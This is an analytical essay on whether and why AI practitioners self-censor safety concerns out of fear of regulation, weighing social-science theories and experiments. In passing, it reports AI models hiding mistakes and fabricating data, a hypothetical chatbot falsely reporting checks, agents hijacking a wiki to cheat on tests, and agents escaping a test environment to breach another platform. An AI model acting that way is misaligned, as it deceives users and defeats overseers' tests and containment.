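# Why some AI practitioners avoid raising safety concerns for fear of regulation

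## What the fear is and how it differs from other reasons for silence

Some people who build or study AI systems hesitate to describe a possible danger in them because they expect listeners to take this as a call for regulation. Regulation here means binding rules that a government makes or enforces, not voluntary standards or a company's own policies. A safety concern is a statement that an AI system or a line of research may cause harm, whatever remedy, if any, the speaker favours.

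Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that a chatbot sometimes deceives its users by reporting checks it never ran. The engineer wants the fault fixed and thinks a few weeks of retraining would be enough, but does not want a new law. The engineer expects colleagues to treat the finding as an argument for one, and so mentions it in a footnote or not at all. The fault is realistic. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

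An engineer could have two different worries about reporting a safety concern. Colleagues may take the engineer for a campaigner, and even a report that everyone understands correctly might help somebody else pass a law that the engineer thinks is harmful. Reporting anonymously would address the first worry but not the second. Both worries are reasonable on their face. A rule written for this year's systems can fit next year's badly, and compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. Whether the fear is justified is a separate question from whether people have it and whether it keeps them quiet.

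### Four claims that often run together

The usual account of this silence contains four claims:

1. Listeners infer from a warning that the speaker supports regulation.
2. Practitioners expect listeners to make that inference.
3. The expectation makes some practitioners stay silent or soften their words.
4. The silence leaves problems unaddressed.

They need different evidence. To find out what listeners infer, researchers could show people a warning about AI that proposes no remedy and ask what they think the speaker wants governments to do. An experiment on other topics comes fairly close. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018), 808 American adults read part of an opinion article by a fictional scientist. Depending on the group, he warned about marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, and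 he never proposed a solution. Readers then rated his politics on a five-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. Compared with readers of the flu or severe weather warnings, those who read about marijuana rated him almost half a point more conservative, and those who read about climate change rated him about a quarter of a point more liberal.

So a warning alone modestly changed how readers saw the speaker's politics, though average ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. Readers also found Wilson less credible on marijuana and climate change than on flu, but in the full sample, the shift in his perceived politics did not explain that loss. The experiment does not fully address the AI case, because guessing someone's party is different from guessing which laws they want, and Americans already had firm political associations with climate change and marijuana.

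Some listeners link AI warnings with regulation, though the two examples here don't show how common this is. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, treated a departing researcher's warning as part of a push for new rules. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay by a sceptic, suggests that some people who warn of disaster stand to gain from the rules, for instance by selling compliance services to AI companies. Its example is a backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

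Whether warnings make listeners want regulation is a separate question. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk and measured, among other things, support for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings of human extinction had raised public interest in regulating AI. This finding does not address the engineer's worry about reputation, because a listener who is unmoved by a warning can still conclude that the speaker wants a law. It does bear on the worry about consequences, because it suggests that one more warning may do less to bring about a new law than the engineer supposes. Later events point the other way, at least among people who make policy demands. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI fears hasten calls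 for regulation*, connected such calls with news that included Anthropic's admission that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons.

Surveys and interviews can show how practitioners expect others to react if they raise safety concerns. Their answers are most useful alongside a measurement of how listeners actually react, because the two can differ, and a mistaken expectation can still keep someone quiet. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, discusses the concern that advocating for policies damages a scientist's credibility with the public and with other scientists. It also cites evidence that climate advocacy does not generally hurt scientists' credibility with the public, particularly when they support widely accepted measures such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

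The claim that expecting regulation causes silence is the hardest to test. Self-censorship means withholding a view because of how one expects others to react. A chilling effect occurs when fear of consequences reduces lawful speech or research across a group. Good evidence would include accounts from people who withheld a concern and name regulation as the reason. A comparison would be better, for example of what the same researchers say before and after a bill appears. Softened wording is harder to detect than silence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. It calls for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's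 prospects.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the United States for tools to slow AI if needed. The signers wanted the government to act, so they had little reason to worry that others would hear their concerns as a call for government action. Counting people who speak up is therefore of limited help in judging how many others stay silent out of fear of regulation.

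Showing that silence caused harm would require evidence that a fault remained because nobody reported it. The engineer might repair the chatbot without telling anyone outside the team, or another group might find the same fault a week later. Silence in public and silence inside the company therefore have different consequences. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies lessons from past disasters to AI, argues that meaningful self-regulation depends on experts being free to speak and act inside their organisations. If that is right, an engineer who prefers self-regulation to law has a particular reason to speak up at work. The argument is based on the history of other technologies, though, and does not measure how many AI faults go unrepaired because somebody kept quiet.

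### Other reasons to say nothing

Someone who never mentions a risk may have no concern to hold back, because they don't believe in the risk or don't think about it much. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers said that out-of-control AI threatening human existence worried them most, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. These figures measure priorities, so a researcher who worries more about fraud could still think extinction possible. Other people regard the subject as somebody else's job. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports interviews in which many participants saw morality as a solved problem or as outside the scope of technological development, while several others wanted regulators to step in.

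Solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy people associate with it, is a borderline case. If the engineer dislikes new laws so much that the chatbot's false reports start to seem harmless, the engineer is not self-censoring, because he or she no longer has a concern to withhold. An outsider could not distinguish this from self-censorship. Some accusations of denial also have nothing to do with law. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, found six speakers who accused researchers and institutions of motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial. Their argument attributed this behavior to how unsettling the risks are.

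Concern about money and reputation is another motive for silence. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations, and researchers may fear that alarming talk will bring on the next one. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) recalls that senior researchers contacted those who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about its effect on the field's development and funding. Yampolskiy also records a "Keep it Quiet" argument that combines this worry with the fear of regulation, so the two can be hard to separate in practice. Embarrassment about hype is a further motive. Critch and Krueger note that too many unreasonable alarms could make the discussion seem inflammatory, and that its association with science fiction could stop people taking it seriously. A researcher with these fears would keep quiet even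 if there were no prospect of regulation.

Some employees stay silent for other reasons, such as a confidentiality agreement or the expectation of trouble from a manager. *Call on AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, quotes an insider who expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI's *New AIWI resource* includes a precedent for this fear, the case of Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google pushed out after executives blocked publication of AI ethics research that her manager had approved. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January protects employees' rights to raise issues, including AI safety issues. Such a policy may reassure an engineer who is afraid of the boss, but it doesn't address fear of what a legislature will do with the finding.

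Finally, some information is dangerous to spread. A researcher who discovers that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen has good reason not to publish the prompt. But the researcher may well report it to a government agency, which someone who fears regulation would be very unlikely to do.

### Two silences

The first case became public in September 2026. Earlier that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hijacked a communally edited German website and used it to cheat during tests. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident secret. They were then dealing with the fallout from a July incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment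 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Lawmakers and researchers had responded by calling for stricter oversight.

Fear of regulation fits that timing, but so does ordinary fear of a second round of bad press. OpenAI pointed to the industry's lack of a clear standard for reporting such behaviour and said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies. It did not immediately answer when Reuters asked why it had waited. From this evidence, nobody outside the company can tell which motive or mixture of motives led it to wait.

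In December 2026 the public again learned of a problem but few of its details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Three government bodies issued a joint warning in general terms and said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin, 2026).

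Disclosure can mean publishing a safety finding or incident, or reporting it to an authority. The companies here had reported to an authority, so fear of regulators is a poor explanation for the missing details. Reluctance to help attackers is a much better one, but it is still a guess because Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the US National Security Agency.

### What "regulation" can mean

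An engineer who dreads regulation and a colleague who wants it may be thinking of different measures. Incident reporting, one of the mildest, requires a developer to notify an authority of certain failures by a deadline. According to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), a European code that OpenAI signed already sets such deadlines, but they did not cover the German website affair. Companies choose whether to sign the code, so it is not quite regulation in the sense used here, but a law could impose the same deadlines on every developer.

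Licensing is a much larger step, because a developer then needs permission before building or releasing a system. A moratorium, which halts some work for a time, goes further, as does a ban. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* reports that industry insiders have demanded strong measures such as enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked instead for a way to slow AI that the government would use only if needed.

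Someone who opposes one of these may not oppose the others. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers how governments should treat AI systems that have subjective experiences. On a scale where zero is neutral, passing regulation now scored an average of -0.09, so the researchers as a group were close to indifferent. They clearly rejected the option of passing no regulation, now or ever, which scored -1.17. The topic is narrow, and these results may not carry over to deceptive chatbots.

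The reasons for objecting differ too. A reporting rule takes staff time and exposes embarrassing facts. Licensing gives officials a veto and creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. A large developer that helps write the licence conditions could set ones that smaller rivals cannot meet. The engineer with the deceptive chatbot might oppose licensing for that reason without objecting to a duty to report the fault.

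Much then depends on whether the engineer expects mild measures to stay mild. Yampolskiy describes developers who fear that any first concession will lead to extra safety costs, slower progress, a moratorium like the one on human cloning, or an outright ban on research. People who reason this way will resist even a reporting rule they would find harmless on its own.

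## The argument for keeping quiet, and how silence spreads

The "Keep it Quiet" argument that Yampolskiy recorded in 2021 fills only three sentences. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Public concern about AI endangers research funding and could bring on another AI winter.
2. Public concern makes government regulation more likely.
3. Public concern harms the reputation of the field.
4. These losses outweigh the good that public discussion would do.

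The conclusion is that practitioners should avoid publicly discussing AI's risks and the capabilities that advanced systems may have. Yampolskiy does not state the last premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. All four premises are consistent with AI being dangerous, so a person could accept them, be very worried, and still say nothing. Yampolskiy lists the argument under "biased objections", beside the complaint that safety work slows research. That label concerns people's motives, but someone with a stake in the industry can still be right that a warning will help bring about a law.

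The funding premise is the weakest. Earlier AI winters followed disappointed expectations, not alarm about what the technology might do. Critch and Krueger recall a prediction that the boom of the 2010s would end in another winter. It had not come when they wrote in 2020, and it still has not, though public warnings have multiplied since. If the concern is funding, keeping quiet about capabilities would make more sense than keeping quiet about risks, because overselling a technology sets investors up for disappointment. In practice the two are hard to separate, since anyone who warns that AI may soon outwit its makers is also making a large claim about what it can do.

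The premise about reputation has some merit, but silence can also damage a reputation. Yampolskiy himself draws a comparison with tobacco companies, whose representatives assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The remaining argument for silence, which concerns regulation, is considerably stronger than a three-sentence summary suggests.

### The case against early rules

An opponent of early regulation can first argue that it is hard to target well. Lawmakers who act before much has gone wrong have to guess what will go wrong, and they have to define what the law covers by features of current systems. For example, a law covering every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would catch large models that do no harm and miss a small one connected to a bank's payment system. In a later survey, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean quote a sceptic who observed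 that nobody rushed to write rules for aeroplanes "before we figured out how they'd fly in the first place". They reply that the comparison fails because AI is already in use. That is a good argument for regulating a chatbot that deceives its users today, but a weaker one for a law about systems that nobody has built.

A badly aimed rule matters more because it is hard to remove. Belgium, for example, passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2003 and repealed it only in 2025. An official who repeals a safety rule takes the blame for the next accident, but nobody is blamed for the useful products the rule prevented. Companies that have paid to comply may also want to keep a rule that holds back newcomers.

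Regulation can also burden small firms more than large ones. If a licence cost $5 million a year, a start-up with an annual budget of $10 million would spend half of it on the licence, while a company with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.05%. The large company might reasonably welcome the rule. If small firms closed as a result, fewer independent teams would be left to find faults in the large company's products, so a person could oppose the licence on safety grounds as well as economic ones.

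Together, these points explain how a modest warning could seem to do more harm than good. A rule passed in response may last a few decades, even if the fault itself lasts only a few weeks. Lawmakers can reduce all three problems by exempting small developers or by writing a law that expires unless they renew it. Opponents of early rules will answer that exemptions shrink and that legislatures renew expiring laws out of habit. Neither view is absurd, and how much practitioners fear early rules will depend heavily on which seems more likely to them.

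A person can also want warnings without trusting regulation. Yampolskiy thinks AI developers have too little fear, but he considers it unreasonable to rely on government rules to prevent AI risks because laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have worked so poorly.

### Russell's replies and the nuclear example

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered people who treat any mention of risk as an attack on AI. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had complained that gloomy predictions overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars. Russell found it bizarre to equate mentioning risks with being against AI, and asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".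 He suspects that some of this hostility comes from tribalism.

The point of the question is that looking for ways a machine can fail is an ordinary part of building it. Russell made the same point against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would take care of serious risks from AI, so calling attention to them was inappropriate. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, which means Pinker was relying on an activity he wanted people to do less of.

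The comparison with nuclear safety engineers answers the charge that anyone who reports a fault must be against AI. It helps less with an engineer's fear of being misunderstood. The engineer already knows that reporting a deceptive chatbot is ordinary engineering, but expects colleagues to take the report as a political statement. The comparison is also unlikely to reassure anyone who dreads regulation, because nuclear power is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world.

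Russell's other reply is that if developers fail to deal with the risks of AI, there will be no benefits to enjoy. His evidence is the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which he says severely curtailed the growth of nuclear power. Italy gave it up in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to follow. From 1991 to 2010, the world's net nuclear capacity grew about a tenth as much per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

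The timing fits Russell's account, but comparing the years before and after an accident cannot show how much of the change the accident caused. American utilities began cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, several years before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and building costs rose. Critics of nuclear regulation blame the rules for much of that rise in costs. They say regulators changed requirements during construction, builders had to redo finished work, and each delay increased interest costs. If the critics are right, regulation seriously damaged an industry that had not yet had a famous accident, which is what advocates of silence fear will happen to AI.

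The evidence from Europe supports Russell better. Italy made a political decision to abandon nuclear power after a referendum that followed Chernobyl, and Germany sped up its exit after Fukushima. Closing an industry is about the most severe regulation a government can impose. In these cases the accident prompted the regulation, so blaming one doesn't rule out blaming the other.

Chernobyl also shows the harm silence can do. Soviet engineers had observed a dangerous flaw in the control rods of the same type of reactor at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how serious it was. The example is not a close match, because Soviet secrecy had little to do with fear of regulators, but the accident that followed badly hurt the industry in other countries. On the whole, the nuclear record gives a practitioner who dislikes regulation reason to fear both rules that grow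 without an accident and the much harsher ones that come after it.

### Weighing whether to speak

The two fears can go into one comparison. For a practitioner who cares about consequences, speaking is worthwhile if

pB + rD > qC + s

On the left, p is the chance that speaking up gets the problem fixed, B is the direct value of the fix, r is how much speaking up lowers the chance of an accident, and D is the cost of the rules that would follow an accident. On the right, q is how much speaking up raises the chance of regulation now, C is the cost of that regulation, and s is the personal harm to the speaker, such as a lost promotion or coldness from colleagues.

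Suppose the engineer with the deceptive chatbot puts p at 0.2, B at 10, q at 0.05, C at 100 and s at 1. These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. If the engineer ignores accidents, the expected benefit of speaking is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 + 1 = 6, so the engineer keeps quiet. Now suppose that speaking would also lower the chance of an accident by 0.05, and that the rules after an accident would mean a loss of 200. That adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 to the benefit, for a total of 12, which is more than the loss of 6. The engineer dislikes regulation as much as before, but avoiding it now accounts for most of the benefit of speaking.

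This result holds only if the fault is fairly dangerous. If speaking has a 20% chance of getting the fault repaired, it lowers the chance of an accident by 0.05 only if the unrepaired fault had a 25% chance of causing one. The two sides balance when r is 0.02, which corresponds to a 10% chance that the unrepaired fault causes an accident. For a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a major accident, r falls to 0.0002 and the extra term is worth 0.04, which is too small to change the result. (A warning might also lead other companies to check their own systems, which would make r larger.) Russell's argument about accidents is therefore strongest for severe dangers, and gives little reason to publicise an ordinary bug.

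Reporting an ordinary bug is also less likely to lead to a law. If q is 0.005 instead of 0.05, the expected loss from speaking falls to 1.5, and the engineer should speak even if the calculation leaves out accidents. Roughly the same calculation applies to a report that stays inside the company, where no legislator will hear of it. Someone who thinks this way has little excuse for hiding a fault from the team that could repair it, however strong the case for hiding it from the public.

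Protection from retaliation would not be enough to make speaking up worthwhile, because with s at zero and the other original numbers unchanged, the benefit is still only 2 and the downside is 5. An engineer who considered only personal gains and losses, however, would count all of s but almost none of B, C or D, and would stay quiet about nearly everything.

People cannot measure most of these quantities, so the comparison is no better than the guesses that go into it, but it does show where people disagree. Someone who thinks early rules would be moderate and well made will set C low, while someone who expects lawmakers to act in anger after a disaster will set D high. Anyone who wants regulation will treat C as a benefit and make it negative. With C at −100, the right side of the original comparison becomes −5 + 1 = −4, and speaking is easily worthwhile. Two engineers can therefore find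 the same fault and agree on how dangerous it is, but behave differently because one of them wants regulation.

### What listeners learn from a warning

Listeners who notice that difference can use it to guess what a speaker wants. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, by the economist Glenn Loury (1994), bases a theory of self-censorship on such guesses. Audiences in a political argument usually consider more than the literal meaning of a statement. They also ask, in Loury's words, "What type of person would say such a thing?" This is sensible, because people with different aims may be trying to manipulate them. Speakers know that audiences do this, so they choose their words accordingly.

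The people most faithful to a community's values are usually also the ones who most want to stay in good standing there. The community tends to shut out anyone who speaks in ways that offend those values, so a person who does so anyway is more likely than average not to share them. Faithful members who foresee this keep quiet, which leaves the offending remarks to the people who care least about belonging. Such remarks then become stronger evidence that the speaker doesn't share the community's values, which gives the next faithful member even more reason to keep quiet.

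Suppose 100 people at AI companies know of a problem, and 20 of them want regulation. If all 100 speak, 20% of the warnings come from supporters of regulation, so a listener who assumes that a speaker wants a law will usually be wrong. The table shows what happens if all 20 supporters keep talking but some of the other 80 fall silent because they fear being mistaken for supporters.

| Silent, out of the 80 who do not want regulation | Warnings | Share from supporters of regulation |
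|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 75 | 25 | 80% |

By the last row, the listener's assumption is right four times out of five. It became accurate because people acted on it. Nobody has changed their mind about regulation, and the problem is as real as when 100 people were describing it. An onlooker could also draw a worse conclusion, that three quarters of the people in a position to know see nothing wrong.

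Silence has this effect only when one side falls silent more than the other. If three quarters of the supporters fell silent too, 5 supporters and 20 others would still be speaking, and supporters' share would return to 20%. So the theory holds only if opponents of regulation lose more than supporters do when colleagues take them for campaigners. That seems plausible inside a company where most people dislike regulation. In a group of safety researchers, the pressure could be reversed, and a member who thought a danger was overblown might keep quiet.

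Loury's best example is the campaign to make American universities sell their shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. Some university presidents opposed apartheid but doubted that selling would help. Loury thinks it plausible that those most committed to fighting racism were also the most afraid of looking indifferent to it, so they gave in early. The presidents still resisting in public were increasingly those without that commitment. Public resistance therefore became an accurate sign of indifference, which made it even harder for a committed doubter to speak. Loury acknowledges exceptions, naming well-known liberals who opposed the policy openly. The account is also a reconstruction, without a count of who believed what.

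An engineer could say, "I don't want a new law, but this chatbot deceives people." Loury doubts that such disclaimers work, because people have heard "Some of my best friends are…, but…" so often that they now take the opening as a sign of the prejudice it denies. The engineer's disclaimer may be more convincing if it is backed by a record of opposing particular bills. That record would provide what Loury calls "natural cover", allowing the engineer to report a dangerous fault without being suspected of wanting regulation. Richard Nixon had this kind of cover when he changed American policy towards China, because nobody could take such a firm anti-communist for a sympathiser.

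Loury's theory also covers the engineer's other worry, that a correctly understood report will help somebody else pass a bad law. Loury cites the French writer Jean-François Revel, who observed that conservatives used evidence of Soviet aggression to argue for a military build-up, and that some of their opponents therefore felt they had to deny it. People can come to resent a fact because their opponents can use it. Natural cover doesn't help here, because a warning from an opponent of regulation would be especially useful to the people who want the law.

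*Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* (Loury, 2026) reduces the decision whether to speak to two quantities, the chance of persuading the audience and the harm to the speaker's reputation if the audience misjudges them. These correspond roughly to p and s in the inequality. Fear of regulation adds another quantity, qC, which can keep a person silent even when the audience is friendly and easily persuaded.

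The lecture also proposes remedies, including anonymity and structured debate. For research on racial inequality, Loury suggests permanent units that answer factual questions, publish under the institution's name and may not recommend policies. If a similar unit reported on AI incidents, its reports would be harder to interpret as demands for regulation, because everyone would know that the unit was not allowed to recommend policies, though legislators could still use the reports.

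### Counting heads

In Loury's account, practitioners stay silent because they fear what a warning would reveal about them. The German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann offered a simpler motive in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the fear of isolation. She argued that people notice which opinions are gaining support around them and speak more readily when they share those opinions. The gaining side therefore seems larger than it is and the losing side smaller, so a few more people on the losing side stop talking.

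Noelle-Neumann tested this with surveys of 1,000 to 2,000 people in West Germany, which asked them to imagine a conversation on a long train journey. In an August 1972 survey, she compared two groups who both expected socialism to take hold there. Of those who welcomed this, 53% said they would like to discuss it with the other passengers. Only 28% of those who saw it as a danger said the same, although they were the larger group. The gap appeared whether or not people were interested in politics.

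A 1971 survey on whether to recognise East Germany found roughly equal numbers for and against, and each side tended to think it had the majority. But 70% of supporters thought support would grow over the next year, while only 29% of opponents thought opposition would. Noelle-Neumann hypothesised that when people expect the balance of opinion to change, they decide whether to speak based on the future they expect rather than the present. An engineer who thinks colleagues are slowly coming to share safety concerns might then speak up while still in the minority.

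On two of the twelve topics, however, minorities of 17 to 25% were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann thought they were a hard core who had grown used to isolation. The few who kept raising AI risks when most of the field ignored them may have been similar. If so, their openness is weak evidence of how an ordinary engineer would behave.

Later research supports the basic idea but makes the effect look small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and their willingness to express it, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The correlation rose to 0.34, or about 12% of the variation, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. Close colleagues may be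 more like friends than like strangers, so the higher figure could be the better guide to an AI laboratory, but that is a guess. Most studies also don't follow people over time, which is necessary to observe a spiral. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* used a three-wave survey to follow changes in opinion about unemployment and found support for the claim that the process unfolds over time.

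In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. He argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification. The term covers more than silence, since it includes professing a view one doesn't hold. An engineer who worries about the chatbot but tells a meeting that it is fine is falsifying a preference, not just self-censoring by keeping quiet.

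Hidden opinions can come out suddenly. Suppose ten engineers all know about the chatbot, and each will speak once enough others have. One will speak without waiting for anyone. Two need 2 others to speak first, and the remaining seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first engineer speaks, but nobody is willing to be second. Now suppose one of the engineers who needed 2 others needs only 1. That engineer speaks second, which is enough to bring in the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. A manager would see the whole team complaining instead of one person, although only one engineer had become slightly more willing to speak.

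Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that falsifying one's preferences is a burden and that people dislike doing it, which helps explain why they stop once it feels safe. Onlookers are surprised when this happens if they took the earlier statements at face value, and there is experimental evidence that people do so. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared what college students said about sensitive political topics in private and in public. As Orlando describes the experiment in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, students at two Californian universities rated statements about topics such as illegal immigration and the removal of Confederate statues. One randomly chosen group was guaranteed anonymity, and the other learned that fellow students might see their answers.

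Students' public answers shifted towards views they thought acceptable, and were 30 to 50% less informative about what individuals believed. Independents and Republicans, who had more reason to feel at odds with other students, shifted more than Democrats. Other students who tried to predict the answers tended to take the public statements as sincere unless the researchers drew attention to the social pressure. A company may therefore conclude that engineers who hedge in meetings are not worried. Reporting a software fault differs from rating a political statement, though, and the experiment would apply best to workplaces where talking about AI risk already signals a political side.

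### When the subject becomes political

Critch and Krueger foresaw that this might happen. Their list of conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely includes a breakdown in people's ability to discuss the danger. One cause they consider is politicisation, in which positions on a risk become tied to political ideologies, as has happened with climate change in the United States. They focus more on what a whole society fails to notice when discussion goes wrong, whereas Loury and Noelle-Neumann begin with the individual who decides whether to talk.

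They describe damage beyond missing warnings. Researchers improve their judgement by arguing with one another, so someone who never mentions a worry never learns that it is mistaken, or that a colleague has solved the problem. They cite work suggesting that political and reputational pressures can influence which problems scientists choose to study. If so, the experiment that would have raised a concern might never be done. They also list secrecy about dangerous information as an obstacle.

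Critch and Krueger ask whether researchers feel free to speak, and they want somebody to track whether experts and the public agree about AI risk. They offer no technical research that would help with either task and suggest that social scientists take up both.

### What each theory predicts

Promising practitioners anonymity would be a fairly sharp test of why they keep quiet. If they fear what colleagues will think of them, as in Loury's theory, anonymity should bring out many more concerns. If they fear regulation itself, anonymity should make much less difference. If solution aversion has led them to dismiss the risks, they would have nothing to report either way.

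The inequality predicts that when a bill is close to passing, its opponents will say less in public than they did a year earlier, because one more warning could decide the outcome and q is therefore higher. Supporters should say more, while reports inside companies should change little. The prediction is less clear after a serious accident, because people who had feared early rules might decide that worse rules were coming and speak up in the hope of preventing a second accident.

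If Loury's theory is right, supporters of regulation should make up a larger share of the practitioners who warn in public than of practitioners overall, and that share should grow as the topic becomes more contentious. Surveys of practitioners' views on regulation could help test this. Practitioners with a record of opposing regulation should also speak more freely than colleagues whose views are unknown. Loury also expects certain habits of speech, such as declaring good values before making any factual claim and citing "complexity" instead of a cause. In AI, practitioners might write a paragraph about the technology's benefits before each admission of a fault. They might also do this out of politeness, so style alone would be weak evidence.

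In Noelle-Neumann's theory, whether practitioners speak up depends less on their position on regulation than on whether that position seems to be winning. Supporters of regulation would therefore also fall silent when they think opinion has turned against them. Loury's theory doesn't predict this where a warning offends nobody. A researcher could check by asking the same people, several times over a few years, what they think most colleagues believe, what they expect colleagues to believe next year, and whether they would raise a concern at a conference.

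Kuran's theory predicts a wide gap between what practitioners say in confidence and what they say in public, and then at some point a rush of people saying openly what they had long thought, after an event that looks too small to explain it. This is the hardest prediction to use in advance, because surveys can measure the gap but are much less likely to show when the rush will come. The timing depends on how many others each person needs to see speak openly first, and most people have never had reason to work that out.

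## Experiments on denying a problem because its remedy is disliked

Many people can suddenly start speaking openly, as Kuran describes, only if they still believe what they had kept to themselves. Some may stop believing it because of solution aversion, the tendency to deny a problem when one dislikes its remedy. Psychologists have tested for this tendency in experiments on members of the public.

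### The original studies

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tried to explain why American Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. They suspected that the usual remedies put Republicans off more than the problem did. Three of their four studies concerned environmental science and combined correlational evidence with experiments, and the fourth concerned crime. The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, according to *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, a Duke Today news release from the researchers' university.

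In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a policy response that emphasised either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or the free market, for example through innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who saw the regulatory version expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market version. Democrats' answers did not differ between the two versions.

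Republicans predicted less warming after reading about a carbon tax. A reader who expects a policy to work might reasonably predict less warming, but by the same reasoning, a Republican who thinks regulation is useless should have predicted more.

Many people outside the 22% may have accepted that the planet was warming, because someone who expected 3 degrees of warming was grouped with someone who expected none. The gap between the two versions also doesn't show whether reading about regulation lowered belief or reading about green technology raised it. To find out, researchers would need a third group that read about no remedy. That group would also be the closest match to an engineer who reports a fault without proposing a law.

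The size of the effect is uncertain too. If half of a sample of 120 were Republicans, about 30 would see each version. The 95% confidence interval for a gap of 33 percentage points would then run from about 10 to 56 points.

The crime experiment found solution aversion on the left too. Participants considered violent home break-ins alongside a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposal was for looser laws. Liking a remedy may also make a problem seem bigger. If so, someone who wants AI licensing could be too quick to believe a report of a dangerous model, just as an opponent could be too quick to dismiss it.

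Campbell and Kay interpret their results as motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to avoid believing what they don't want to believe. A more charitable explanation is that a Republican who sees a warming forecast next to a carbon tax might suspect that somebody chose the forecast to support the tax, and discount it for that reason. That Republican would be doing what Loury's listeners do when they ask what type of person would say such a thing. The percentages fit both explanations, but the difference matters to practitioners, because a speaker with a record of opposing regulation could overcome suspicion but would have less success with a listener who can't bear the remedy.

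### Later tests

There are few direct replications, which repeat an experiment with the same materials and new participants. The closest is *Not My Pandemic* (2021), which adapted the design to COVID-19. In September 2020, its researchers recruited 611 Americans online, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, and kept the 438 who finished the survey and passed attention checks. Each participant watched a one-minute video that emphasised either strict government policies or market competition. Both videos ended with experts forecasting 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own forecasts for both cases.

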